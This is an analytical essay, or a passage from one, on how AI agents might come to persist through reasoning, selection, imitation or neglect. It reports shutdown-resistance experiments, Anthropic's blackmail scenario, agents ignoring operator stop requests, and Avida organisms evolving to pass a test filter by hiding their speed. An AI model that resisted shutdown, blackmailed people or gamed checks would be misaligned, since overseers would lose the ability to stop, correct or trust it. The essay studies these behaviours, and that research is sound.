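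The transmission term can also be positive. If ordinary agents pick up a persistence note from messages, the share of lingering agents may rise even when both types survive and copy equally well. Without lineage records, a rising share in a company's logs is therefore not enough to show selection. At the m/c balance, new cases make the transmission term positive, lingering agents' disadvantage in survival or copying makes the selection term negative, and the two terms cancel.

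Researchers dispute whether the equation is useful. It follows from definitions alone. The new average is the old agents' values plus any changes, weighted by fitness, and subtracting the old average and rearranging gives the equation. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's answer that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is true but empty. He replies that a child learning the game does need to hear this, and that the equation is useful for defining selection rather than predicting change. A company can therefore use it to separate past changes recorded among its agents into selection and transmission, but forecasting next year's share requires a model of what determines the rates.

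It does explain why the share in the table rises so slowly at first. For a yes-or-no trait, the selection term equals the difference in fitness multiplied by the variance of the trait, z̄(1 − z̄). This variance is one millionth when one agent in a million lingers and a quarter when half of them do, so the same difference in fitness moves the share 250,000 times faster at the midpoint than at the start.

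In this example, a lingering agent has 1.5 successors on average. While lingering agents are rare, the population average is about one, because almost all agents are ordinary. The disposition therefore becomes more common only if more than two thirds of a lingering agent's successors keep it. Below that threshold, it becomes rarer despite better survival and more copies.

This is a simple version of what the chemist Manfred Eigen called the error threshold. As Frank tells it, the first self-copying molecules could not correct errors, so longer sequences picked up more mistakes per copy, and beyond a certain length selection could no longer preserve the information in them. If a model that rewrites agents' instructions gets each line right 99% of the time, a disposition that depends on ten lines survives a rewrite intact about 90% of the time, but one that depends on fifty lines survives only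 61% of the time, which is less than two thirds. A short instruction to keep running would therefore spread under conditions where an elaborate survival strategy would be lost. Exact file copying removes this limit, which is one reason *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* emphasizes exact copies.

Frank adds that timing matters, since a lineage can change many times between rounds of selection. In several animal species, males seem to pass on more mutations than females, probably because the cells that become sperm divide more often. An agent that edits its own memory can also change many times before it is copied. If it rewrites its memory file ten times between copies, and each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping the note that keeps it running, the note will still be there only about 60% of the time when the company makes the next copy.

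## Can agents become common by outlasting others without copying?

A type of agent can become common without copying itself if its members last much longer than other agents and so accumulate. Unlike growth by copying, this accumulation normally levels off.

Suppose a company launches 1,000 agents a week from a fixed design, and nobody copies any of them. Of each week's agents, 990 stop after one week and 10 run for 50 weeks. After a year, 990 short-lived agents and 500 long-lived ones are running at any moment, so the long-lived type makes up 34% of running agents despite being only 1% of launches.

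### Launch rate times lifetime

Queueing theorists call the rule behind this calculation Little's law. Once a system has settled down, the average number of things in it equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays:

number running = launches per week × mean lifetime in weeks.

The rule also explains why the number of lingering agents levelled off at about 500 in one version of the opening example. The company launched 50 a day and they lasted ten days on average, which gives 50 × 10 = 500.

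Dividing one type's number by the other's gives the odds:

odds in the fleet = odds among launches × ratio of mean lifetimes.

The odds here are 1/99 × 50, or about 0.51. A longer life multiplies the odds only once, while a copying advantage multiplies them every week. A type that makes up one launch in a million would therefore have to last a million times as long as ordinary agents to reach half the fleet. If ordinary agents last a week, that is about 19,000 years. The fast type in the earlier calculation was just as rare but spread by copying, and it needed only about 28 weeks to reach half the fleet.

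The ratio is much easier to reach when ordinary agents run only briefly. If most agents run for ten minutes and one launch in a thousand lingers, the lingering agents need to last only a week to make up half of everything running. In such a fleet, neglected agents can become the majority even though few are launched and they aren't at all good at surviving.

If nobody ever deletes the lingering agents, their number keeps rising. At 10 launches a week, they match the 990 ordinary agents after 99 weeks and make up 90% of the fleet after about 17 years. But they increase by only 10 a week, however many there are. The table compares this with ten agents that copy themselves at a rate 0.05 a week above their deletion rate, with no further launches.

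| Weeks | 10 launched a week, each lasting 50 weeks | 10 launched a week, never deleted | 10 founders that copy themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| 50 | 500 | 500 | 122 |
| 90 | 500 | 900 | 900 |
| 150 | 500 | 1,500 | 18,000 |
| 200 | 500 | 2,000 | 220,000 |

For the first year and a half, the agents that last without copying outnumber those that copy. Someone who saw only these early counts could easily mistake accumulation for the start of exponential growth, or the reverse.

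### Counting whatever is running

An auditor who lists every agent running at the company today finds that one in three lingers, while a colleague who reads the launch log finds that one in a hundred does. Both counts are correct. They differ because an agent's chance of appearing in a snapshot is proportional to how long it lasts. The average agent the company launches lasts 1.5 weeks, while the average agent on the auditor's list will last 17.4 weeks in total.

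Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. *Relay Races and Revolving Doors* describes a version of it from a 209-mile relay race. The author kept meeting runners who were much faster or much slower, because two runners who keep the same pace at different points on the course never meet. The author had at first thought the format discouraged runners of intermediate speed.

The auditor can undo the bias by dividing each type's number by its mean lifetime. That gives 500/50 = 10 lingering agents for every 990/1 = 990 ordinary ones, which is 1% again. However, this requires complete lifetimes, and a snapshot shows only each agent's current age. Agents that all last 50 weeks are on average 25 weeks old when the auditor finds them.

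Any trait associated with a long life will also look too common. Old agents may have large memory files, for example, because they have had more time to fill them. An auditor who found large files on most old agents might wrongly conclude that the files helped them survive.

### Why old agents look hard to delete

A single batch of agents can also seem to become harder to delete over time, even if no agent in it changes. Vaupel and Yashin (1983), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give an example with two groups whose members leave a population at constant rates, 0.06 for one group and 0.01 for the other. The first group makes up 60% of the population at the start. If the members are agents and the rates are weekly, the average deletion rate is 0.040 at launch, 0.025 after 25 weeks and 0.012 after 75. The average falls because the agents that are easier to delete tend to go first, so the remaining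 batch is made up mostly of those that are harder to delete.

Vaupel and Yashin point out that radioactive uranium behaves the same way. A sample becomes less radioactive over time as the faster-decaying isotope disappears, although no atom becomes more stable with age. The average rate can fall for a while even when both groups' rates are rising, if the weaker group is dying out fast enough.

This effect distorts demographers' estimates. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, built life tables for populations whose members differ in their capacity for long life. They concluded that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age and overestimate how much health and safety measures would lengthen life.

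A company could make a similar mistake. If its year-old agents are rarely deleted, its engineers may think that agents become entrenched as people and other programs come to depend on them. If they are right, a time limit on every agent would help. But if the old agents were hard to stop from their first day, they may ignore the time limit too. Running the same harmless stop test on each agent at launch and after 30 weeks would help distinguish the two explanations. If sorting is the whole explanation, the survivors will do about as well in both tests.

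Comparing average deletion rates between companies can also mislead. Suppose two companies each start with 1,000 agents, 50 of which linger, and both delete lingering agents at a rate of 0.02 a week. The strict company deletes ordinary agents at 0.5 a week and the lax one at 0.1. After 15 weeks, the strict company has 38 agents left, about 37 of them lingering, and its average deletion rate is 0.027. The lax company has 249 left, also with about 37 lingering, and its average rate is 0.088. The strict company's average is less than a third of the lax company's, even though it deletes ordinary agents faster and lingering agents at the same rate. Vaupel and Yashin describe the same effect in human populations, where a disadvantaged group can seem to have lower death rates in old age because its frailest members died young.

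### Does survival alone count as natural selection?

Lewontin's conditions refer to parents and offspring, and agents that persist without copying have neither. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, treats reproduction as central to Darwinism. But Bouchard (2008), in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, argues that differences in how long lineages last can also measure fitness. One of his examples is the quaking aspen, which can send up new trunks from a shared root system. A grove can grow this way for thousands of years instead of seeding new trees.

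In *Darwinizing Gaia*, the biologist W. Ford Doolittle applies a similar idea to the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its physical surroundings form a system that tends to keep the Earth habitable. The Earth has no offspring, so the hypothesis makes no sense under Lewontin's conditions. Doolittle considers what would follow if those conditions also covered differences in persistence.

*Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) accepts that survival alone can change the mix of types in a population. But Papale objects that a population that only loses members will probably die out before any of them accumulate useful changes. He also doubts that the aspen is an example of selection without reproduction. New trunks grow from old ones and can share their distinctive traits, so the grove is more like a population of trunks that reproduce.

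Papale uses Godfrey-Smith's distinction between explaining how common a trait is and explaining where it came from. Survival explains why a third of the company's agents remain, but not how any agent could have acquired an elaborate method of avoiding deletion.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) illustrates the difference between simple sorting and cumulative selection. When gravel is poured through finer and finer meshes, only the smallest stones reach the bottom, but the last mesh alone would have sorted them just as well, and none of the stones has changed. In cumulative selection, new changes build on earlier ones. With a lock of 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10^25 years to hit a given phrase. If each correct letter stays in place once found, it takes about ten minutes.

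Adding searchers barely helps. By Arthur's calculation, a billion searchers making a billion independent guesses each could expect to find a sequence of only 12 letters. A company that launches every agent from the same fixed design has much the same problem, because each launch starts the search again. It may often produce an agent that fails to write "finished", but it will practically never produce one with a dozen survival tricks that work only in combination.

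Arthur argues that a single lasting entity can keep earlier gains without copying, but only if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and changes do not come so fast that they wipe out previous gains. An AI agent that rewrites its own memory might meet these conditions. Suppose each ordinary agent has a 1% chance of writing itself a helpful note during its week, and the 10 agents that linger each week do so because they happened to write one. Each lingering agent then has a 1% chance per week of adding a second helpful note. About 40% of them, or four from each week's launches, will do so within 50 weeks. If the first note did not lengthen their lives, only one agent every ten weeks would have both notes.

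So survival allows some accumulation, as long as the survivors keep changing. But when the company deletes an agent, the next agent inherits neither of its notes. The notes that last in an agent's memory also don't necessarily keep it running. A note might last simply because nothing prompts the agent to overwrite it.

Papale's own proposal places the requirement on the population as a whole. Minimal selection requires differences in fitness and what he calls memory, meaning that the present mix of types reflects the past mix. To produce adaptations, the population must also regenerate, with new members replacing lost ones, but the new members need not be offspring of the old. He cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau in which bacteria evolve without having parents. A machine makes them from scratch, records which kinds do well, and uses the results to design the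 next batch.

The 34% ceiling depends on new launches being unaffected by which earlier agents survived. That is a stronger condition than a ban on copying, and it matters more for AI agents than the argument about aspens does. Suppose engineers revise the company's launch design every month to resemble whichever agents ran longest without crashing. They don't copy any agent, but lingering agents will probably make up more than 1% of the next month's launches, and the ceiling no longer holds.

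In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) say that an explanation based on persistence can succeed whether or not biologists agree to call it Darwinian. They describe selection by survival as almost a tautology, since whatever survives has properties that let it survive, but think it can explain a good deal more if the survivors change over time.

### Agents that nobody remembers

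In practice, accumulation without copying is most likely to involve agents that people started and forgot. An OpenClaw agent that wakes up on a schedule could keep running for as long as its server stays on and someone's account is charged for the model, even if its owner has changed jobs.

There appears to be no public count of such agents from 2025 or 2026 that uses a method others could check. Counts of forgotten passwords and access keys, or of idle servers, would be poor substitutes, because passwords and keys don't run anything by themselves and an idle server may have no agent on it.

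Even a careful scan would be easy to misread. If 20% of a company's running agents had no known owner, and such agents lasted 40 times as long as the rest, they would make up only about 0.6% of launches. To find out how often people abandon agents, researchers would have to follow a random sample of launches from many operators until each agent stopped, checking along the way whether its owner still knew about it.

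That would still not explain why the forgotten agents lasted. An agent with no disposition to preserve itself can run for years because the only person who knew the password has left.

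## Must an agent reason about survival in order to persist?

Agents that do something to keep themselves running need not have thought about survival.

An agent that works on a rented server might renew its lease for different reasons. It might have a report due after the lease ends and work out that it can't finish without a server, which is reasoned self-preservation. Or its memory file might contain the line "renew the lease every month" because earlier agents without that line stopped when their leases ran out, and the company made new agents by copying the ones still running. This is selected persistence, and it works even if no agent ever considered what the line was for.

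A simpler explanation is that the operator told the agent to keep paying for the server. Another is that the agent is imitating human writing, since its model learned from text in which system administrators renew leases on time and fictional computers plead for their lives. The payment record would look the same in all four cases.

### The instrumental argument and the selection argument

The argument for reasoned self-preservation goes back to Omohundro and his chess robot. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a version in three steps:

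1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. So agents with such goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. Avoiding shutdown is one form of self-preservation, so these agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that the second step doesn't follow from the first. An agent may have several goals, and survival can help with one while working against another, such as respecting what people want. The agent with the report might also have to stay within a budget, which another month's lease would exceed.

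Thorstad also discusses a formal result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Thornley makes six assumptions, one of which is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button. An agent that meets all six will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. So an agent that cares only about the report has a reason to stop if a replacement would write it better.

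In the selection argument, agents that renew their leases become a larger share of the population because the habit meets Lewontin's three conditions: it varies among agents, helps them last or leave copies, and passes to their copies. None of these conditions requires a goal. The instrumental argument does require one, but it doesn't require a population or a history.

Selection explains why a disposition is common but not how an agent produces the behaviour, so a selected disposition could itself be a tendency to reason about survival. The four explanations still make different predictions in their pure forms.

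| | Reasoned | Selected | Instructed | Imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a history of deletion or copying? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Vanishes when survival no longer serves the task? | Yes | Not usually | Only if the instruction says so | Not reliably |
| Varies with the prompt? | Yes, if the prompt changes the goals or their priority | Only if the disposition is in the prompt or depends on it | Yes | Yes, even if only the story changes |
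| Continues when it harms the task? | No, unless the agent misjudges | Yes, if its carriers still leave enough copies | Yes, if the instruction is that strict | Sometimes |

Suppose the agent finishes its report on Thursday morning. If it was renewing the lease only for the sake of the report, it should now let the lease lapse. But the line in the memory file doesn't mention a report, so an agent that follows the line will pay anyway, even if this uses up the money it needs to buy data for the next report. Deleting the line would show whether the agent depends on it, but not whether the line became common through selection.

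### What the shutdown experiments found

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

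OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt asked models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that Palisade got its early results because the model had two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which mattered more. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of each version of a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

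| Version | Episodes in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes first | 100% |
| Same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The measure was stricter than Palisade's and counted even looking through the files before complying as a failure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions.

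The last row is the most informative because resistance disappeared once survival no longer served the task. The reasoned account predicts this result, but a general urge to stay switched on does not. The warning about replacement is less informative, because a clear instruction had already produced full compliance, which could have hidden a weak preference for survival. The researchers do not rule out such a preference.

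In the comments, a reader objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is instrumental reasoning, and that the clearer instruction had merely outweighed it. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow version of such reasoning, in which the model sees that this shutdown would interrupt this task, but were not evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. The reader saw no real difference, because a model that thinks harder will notice that survival helps with more tasks. But the difference matters for how long agents last, since an agent with only the narrow kind of reasoning has no reason to keep running after its work is done.

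Palisade's later tests seem to suggest the opposite. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted more often when told they would "never run again". But a permanent shutdown also prevents a model from finishing the task later, and the phrase could come from a story about a doomed computer. A better test would announce a permanent shutdown after the task is complete, without any instruction about priorities.

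*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Palisade has suggested another source of resistance. Training on maths and coding mostly rewards correct final answers, so models may learn to work around obstacles. This habit would not require the model to reason about survival during the test.

More recent models mostly stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding work and tested seven models 63,000 times in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, reached 11.7% on the second set, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

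Doubts about the signature don't explain all of the non-compliance, since 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Common stated reasons were that the task came first, that the work was nearly finished, or that the request looked suspicious, though many responses gave no reason. One model, Kimi K3, was warned about its token budget and told to stop, but took the warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These reasons mostly concern the job rather than survival, but a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. The tests also covered only goals in the models' instructions, not goals that the models might have acquired in training.

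### Signs of imitation

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents on a simulated grid where every step used energy and agents died when they ran out. They gave the agents these rules in the prompt but did not tell them to survive. In one test, two agents started with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared energy in 83%.

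Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. The energy rules had not changed, so the model may have been following the kind of story the prompt suggested. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence. The reported percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. In that case, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

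In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to collect a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put survival before the task, probably because human writing is full of survival-oriented reasoning. However, the prompt warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent. An agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure therefore had a task-related reason to avoid the poison.

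*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model judged 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which a model favours keeping the current system when it plays that system but favours switching when it plays the replacement. Most models had rates above 40%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 3.5%.

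More reasoning lowered the rate. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 70% when it reasoned briefly and 38% when it reasoned at length. If models were working out that they needed to survive, one would expect longer reasoning to raise the rate or leave it unchanged. The test may also be measuring loyalty to a role, because a model that simply argued for whichever system it was playing would score 100%, even though a replacement that isn't yet running has nothing to preserve.

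Training on examples can produce similar behaviour directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. When the model later played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, it argued for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real deployments.

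### Why no shutdown test has shown selection

None of these experiments could have detected selection among deployed agents, because a model's resistance had no effect on which models or instructions the researchers used next. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, the software also blocked the agents' commands, so refusing to stop did not keep any agent running longer.

Masumori and Ikegami's agents could reproduce, and in one run their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. But every agent in that run used the same model and rules and remembered only the last three steps, so the growth does not show one inherited type spreading at the expense of another.

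The tests are more useful as evidence of variation. The gap between Qwen and Fable 5 suggests that a company running several models would have agents that differ in how readily they stop. It does not show whether that difference affects how long the agents last or how often people copy them.

### Do AI systems have a stake in their own survival?

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people confuse the goals of software with the drives of evolved creatures. Evolved drives apply across situations and come with a sense of self and an impulse towards self-preservation, while software's goals are narrow, depend on context and involve no self. Boudry doesn't think consciousness is the issue. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no idea what it is doing, but its genes benefit from the deception because their future numbers depend on it. He says a deployed language model doesn't benefit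 in this way, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who makes a similar argument in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. An organism that fails to maintain itself passes nothing on, so self-preservation underlies everything else about it. In machine learning, by contrast, selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and favours whatever performs well on tasks developers care about.

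Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. That leverage could help the system gain other capabilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. On this view, a system with no stake in its own propagation could still help create conditions that give its successors such a stake.

Boudry's criterion can be checked against how a company runs its agents. If every new agent starts from a fixed design, an agent's behaviour doesn't affect how many agents like it come later, and Boudry is right that it has no stake. But if the company copies whatever is still running, memory included, the number of future copies of the renewal line depends on what the line makes agents do. By Boudry's standard, the line then has an interest in the same sense that a gene does.

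Boudry accepts that natural selection in the wild could create unified systems with an instinct for self-preservation, "after millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". But a simple disposition with a large enough advantage could spread within months, as the fast type did in the earlier calculation, and it wouldn't need a unified self.

The lack of a stake doesn't answer the instrumental argument either, because an agent that needs to finish a report has a reason to keep running whether or not it leaves copies. Boudry also says that AI systems will just sit there if nobody asks them anything. That is true of a model between requests, but an agent with a schedule can call its model every hour without anyone asking.

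### How reasoning and selection combine

Agents can begin to preserve themselves because they reason that a task requires it, and selection can then retain the habit after that reason no longer applies. Suppose 100 agents each have a report to write and work out that they must renew their leases to finish it. Half of them write in their memory "renew until the report is done", and the other half write "renew every month". Once the reports are done, the first 50 agents stop renewing and the other 50 continue. If the company then copies whichever agents are still running, all the copies will renew every month, including those that never had a report to write.

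Reasoning also weakens two of the obstacles to selection described earlier. The lineage of a single persistent agent usually dies out by chance, but thousands of agents that share a model could reach the same conclusion in the same week. A capable agent might also plan, in one session, a dozen survival tricks that work only in combination, which blind variation would almost never produce.

Selection could even favour agents for correctly ignoring shutdown requests. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and hid shutdown requests in files that the agents read. The agents should have carried on working, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen never stopped. In a fleet that attackers targeted with fake requests, agents like Qwen would last longer. But without the signature check, Qwen also ignored 47.5% of the operator's requests on the second set of coding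 tasks. If the company replaced the stopped agents with copies of the survivors, its own requests would become less effective too.

### Which remedies suit which cause?

If the agent is following an instruction to keep running, the operator can change the instruction. If it persists to finish a task, the operator can state that stopping comes first, or save the unfinished work so that another agent can complete it. A signature check helps when the agent doubts that a request is genuine. On the second set of coding tasks, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of requests when there was no check, and complied with all of them when there was one. Chin also recommends shutdown mechanisms that do not depend on the agent's agreement, which would work whatever caused the agent to persist.

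Reducing imitated persistence may require a change in training. In an Anthropic test, a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair. Chin reports that Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. Developers could also alter a model's internal activity while it runs. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) examines whether this can make a small model choose "STOP" over "KEEP" without affecting its other answers.

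Stopping selected persistence requires changing what new agents inherit. A retrained model may still follow the renewal line if the company gives it the old memory file, so the company has to remove the line or start new agents from a clean design. But a clean design doesn't prevent reasoned persistence, because any new agent with a deadline can work out that it needs a server.

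## What happened when programs were left to copy and compete?

No shutdown test has shown selection, but researchers have observed it in much simpler programs since the early 1990s. Those programs copied themselves, varied and were deleted, and some types displaced others though none could reason about survival. Language-model agents have had similar opportunities only since late 2024, and there is much less evidence about them.

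### Tierra: shorter programs and parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs share one memory. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he describes starting each run with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The memory held about 60,000 instructions, and programs took turns on the processor. Each program could write only to its own blocks of memory but could read and run any other program's code.

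Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper started deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom. Errors moved a program up, and successfully executing certain difficult instructions moved it down. Faulty programs therefore tended to be deleted early, although the risk of deletion generally rose with age. Offspring inherited their parent's code, with about one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

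Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One kind began with a single flipped bit in the marker for the copying routine. The mutant treated this marker as its own end, so it measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but they could run the copying routine of an intact program nearby.

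Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted these parasites, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that got around the resistance. Later, "hyper-parasites" took processor time from parasites that ran their code and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. These changes took about a billion instructions. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times faster than the ancestor.

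Short programs did well partly because Ray gave every program equal turns on the processor, which favours programs with less to copy. When Ray made turns proportional to program length, length in the long runs stayed near 80 instructions for a long time, then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800.

Fast copying counts as a self-preserving disposition in the broad sense, but the adaptations above work mainly by raising the copy rate, not by helping programs avoid deletion by the reaper. A very long life probably had little benefit in Tierra, because random changes to the memory would eventually break any program the reaper didn't delete.

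### How Avida's organisms came to hide their speed

Avida works much like Tierra. It also starts with a hand-written program that copies itself, but its programs can earn extra running time by performing additional calculations (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, *Computational Life*, 2024).

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria tried to stop Avida's organisms from evolving to copy faster. He wanted to study how they cope with high mutation rates, and faster copying would have confused the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

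Copying rates stayed level at first, then started to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. The system let these organisms through because they seemed not to reproduce, and they copied quickly once back in the main population.

Inherited differences and a filter are enough to produce this behavior, though it looks like deliberate concealment. Suppose two mutants both copy faster than their parents. One copies fast everywhere, so the system deletes it. The other also has a change that halts copying on the test's inputs, so it passes. Inputs in the main population are random and seldom match the test's, so this change rarely slows its copying there. After many rounds, the fast copiers that remain are the ones that halt in the test, although no organism is aware of the test.

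Ofria then gave the test random inputs too. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the calculations that sped them up. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of seeming slow in the test. The system tested each mutant only once, so a fast organism that got through could pass on its advantage to all its descendants. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

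The account is a researcher's recollection and doesn't give the number of runs or organisms, but it shows how a test can select for the ability to pass it. A company that deletes agents for resisting a practice shutdown could similarly select for agents that resist only real ones, if agents inherit differences in how they respond to the two.

### Copying programs from random code

Ray wrote the first self-copying program in Tierra himself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead started with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random characters, in a modified version of a very simple programming language. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran the combined code and split it again. The code could overwrite itself, so either program could change.

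The researchers did not score the programs, and the number of programs stayed constant. A program reproduced by writing its own code over other programs, and it disappeared when other code overwrote it. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and looked for a sudden change in the code's complexity, which indicated that self-copying programs had taken over.

| Starting programs | Rounds | Runs with a takeover |
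|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, with no mutations and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written copier | 128 | 22% |

The researchers conclude that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. If lucky starting code explained the takeovers, many more of the short runs should have had a takeover. Mutation wasn't necessary for takeovers either.

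The last row also illustrates how easily a new lineage can die out by chance. The hand-written copier worked, but it failed to take over in most runs. Half the time it was on the right-hand side of its pair, where the other program's code could destroy it before it copied itself.

In another language, SUBLEQ, no self-copying programs arose from random code even after billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over when the researchers added them. The shortest copier they could write was 60 characters long, which they suspect is too long to arise easily. So copying can emerge without a designer, but only in some environments. Whether it can emerge this way matters less for AI agents, because people already know how to copy them.

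### Spore.fun: five generations and one survivor

Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 to try to make language-model agents reproduce. Each agent issued a cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and used the proceeds to rent servers. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could have children. If the token missed that target by the deadline (14 days, for example), the agent was supposed to destroy itself. Children would inherit their parent's settings with random changes to traits such as how often they posted.

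Phala advertises that in this system "AI agents evolve without human intervention". Hu and Rong (2025) give a more independent account in *Spore in the Wild*, though they relied partly on interviews and data from the developers. They studied blockchain records and 17,214 posts by the original agent, and report two children in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth.

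If each generation's parents all came from the one before, the reproduction number (the average number of children per agent) was 2 in the first generation, then 3, 0.67, 0.25 and 0. On 18 May 2025, the original agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet, but all 13 of its descendants were gone.

The founder outlasted all its descendants, so no inherited trait spread. Even if several descendants had survived, 14 agents would have been too few to distinguish an inherited advantage from luck.

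People who bought the tokens ultimately paid for the agents, and Hu and Rong conclude that online hype affected the agents' prospects more than anything in their initial design. Traders known as snipers wiped out early launches by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared, so the developers changed how agents launched tokens. The developers also had a switch that could stop any agent. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), token holders voted on the child agents' traits. All of this is hard to reconcile with Phala's claim.

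*Conversable Complexity* (2026) emphasises that selection in Spore.fun came from markets and online attention rather than preset benchmarks. But the developers chose the $500,000 threshold, so the market determined only which agents met it.

The two second-generation agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code and the same language model. Within about two weeks, Adam was posting that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its children, while Eve welcomed human suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what each agent had stored in its memory from social media. The difference affected the next generation's design through a developer, Tong, who set different rules for each agent's descendants. Both family lines died out.

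### Automaton and other agents that must pay their way

TBPN Digest (2026) reported in February on Automaton, an open-source program by Sigil Wen that gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet so that it can rent servers and pay for its own model. The agent can also edit its code and is supposed to earn enough to cover its costs. Wen's project, Conway Research, describes Automaton as self-replicating and says it needs no human operator. It also says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." On the same page, Wen announces that he has bought more servers for the agents to run on.

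COAI Research's *Position* calls the project's claim to have built such an AI "provocative". There appears to be no independent count of how many automatons ran, how long they lasted or how many covered their own costs. There also appears to be no evidence that any left copies with inherited differences, or that any such difference spread.

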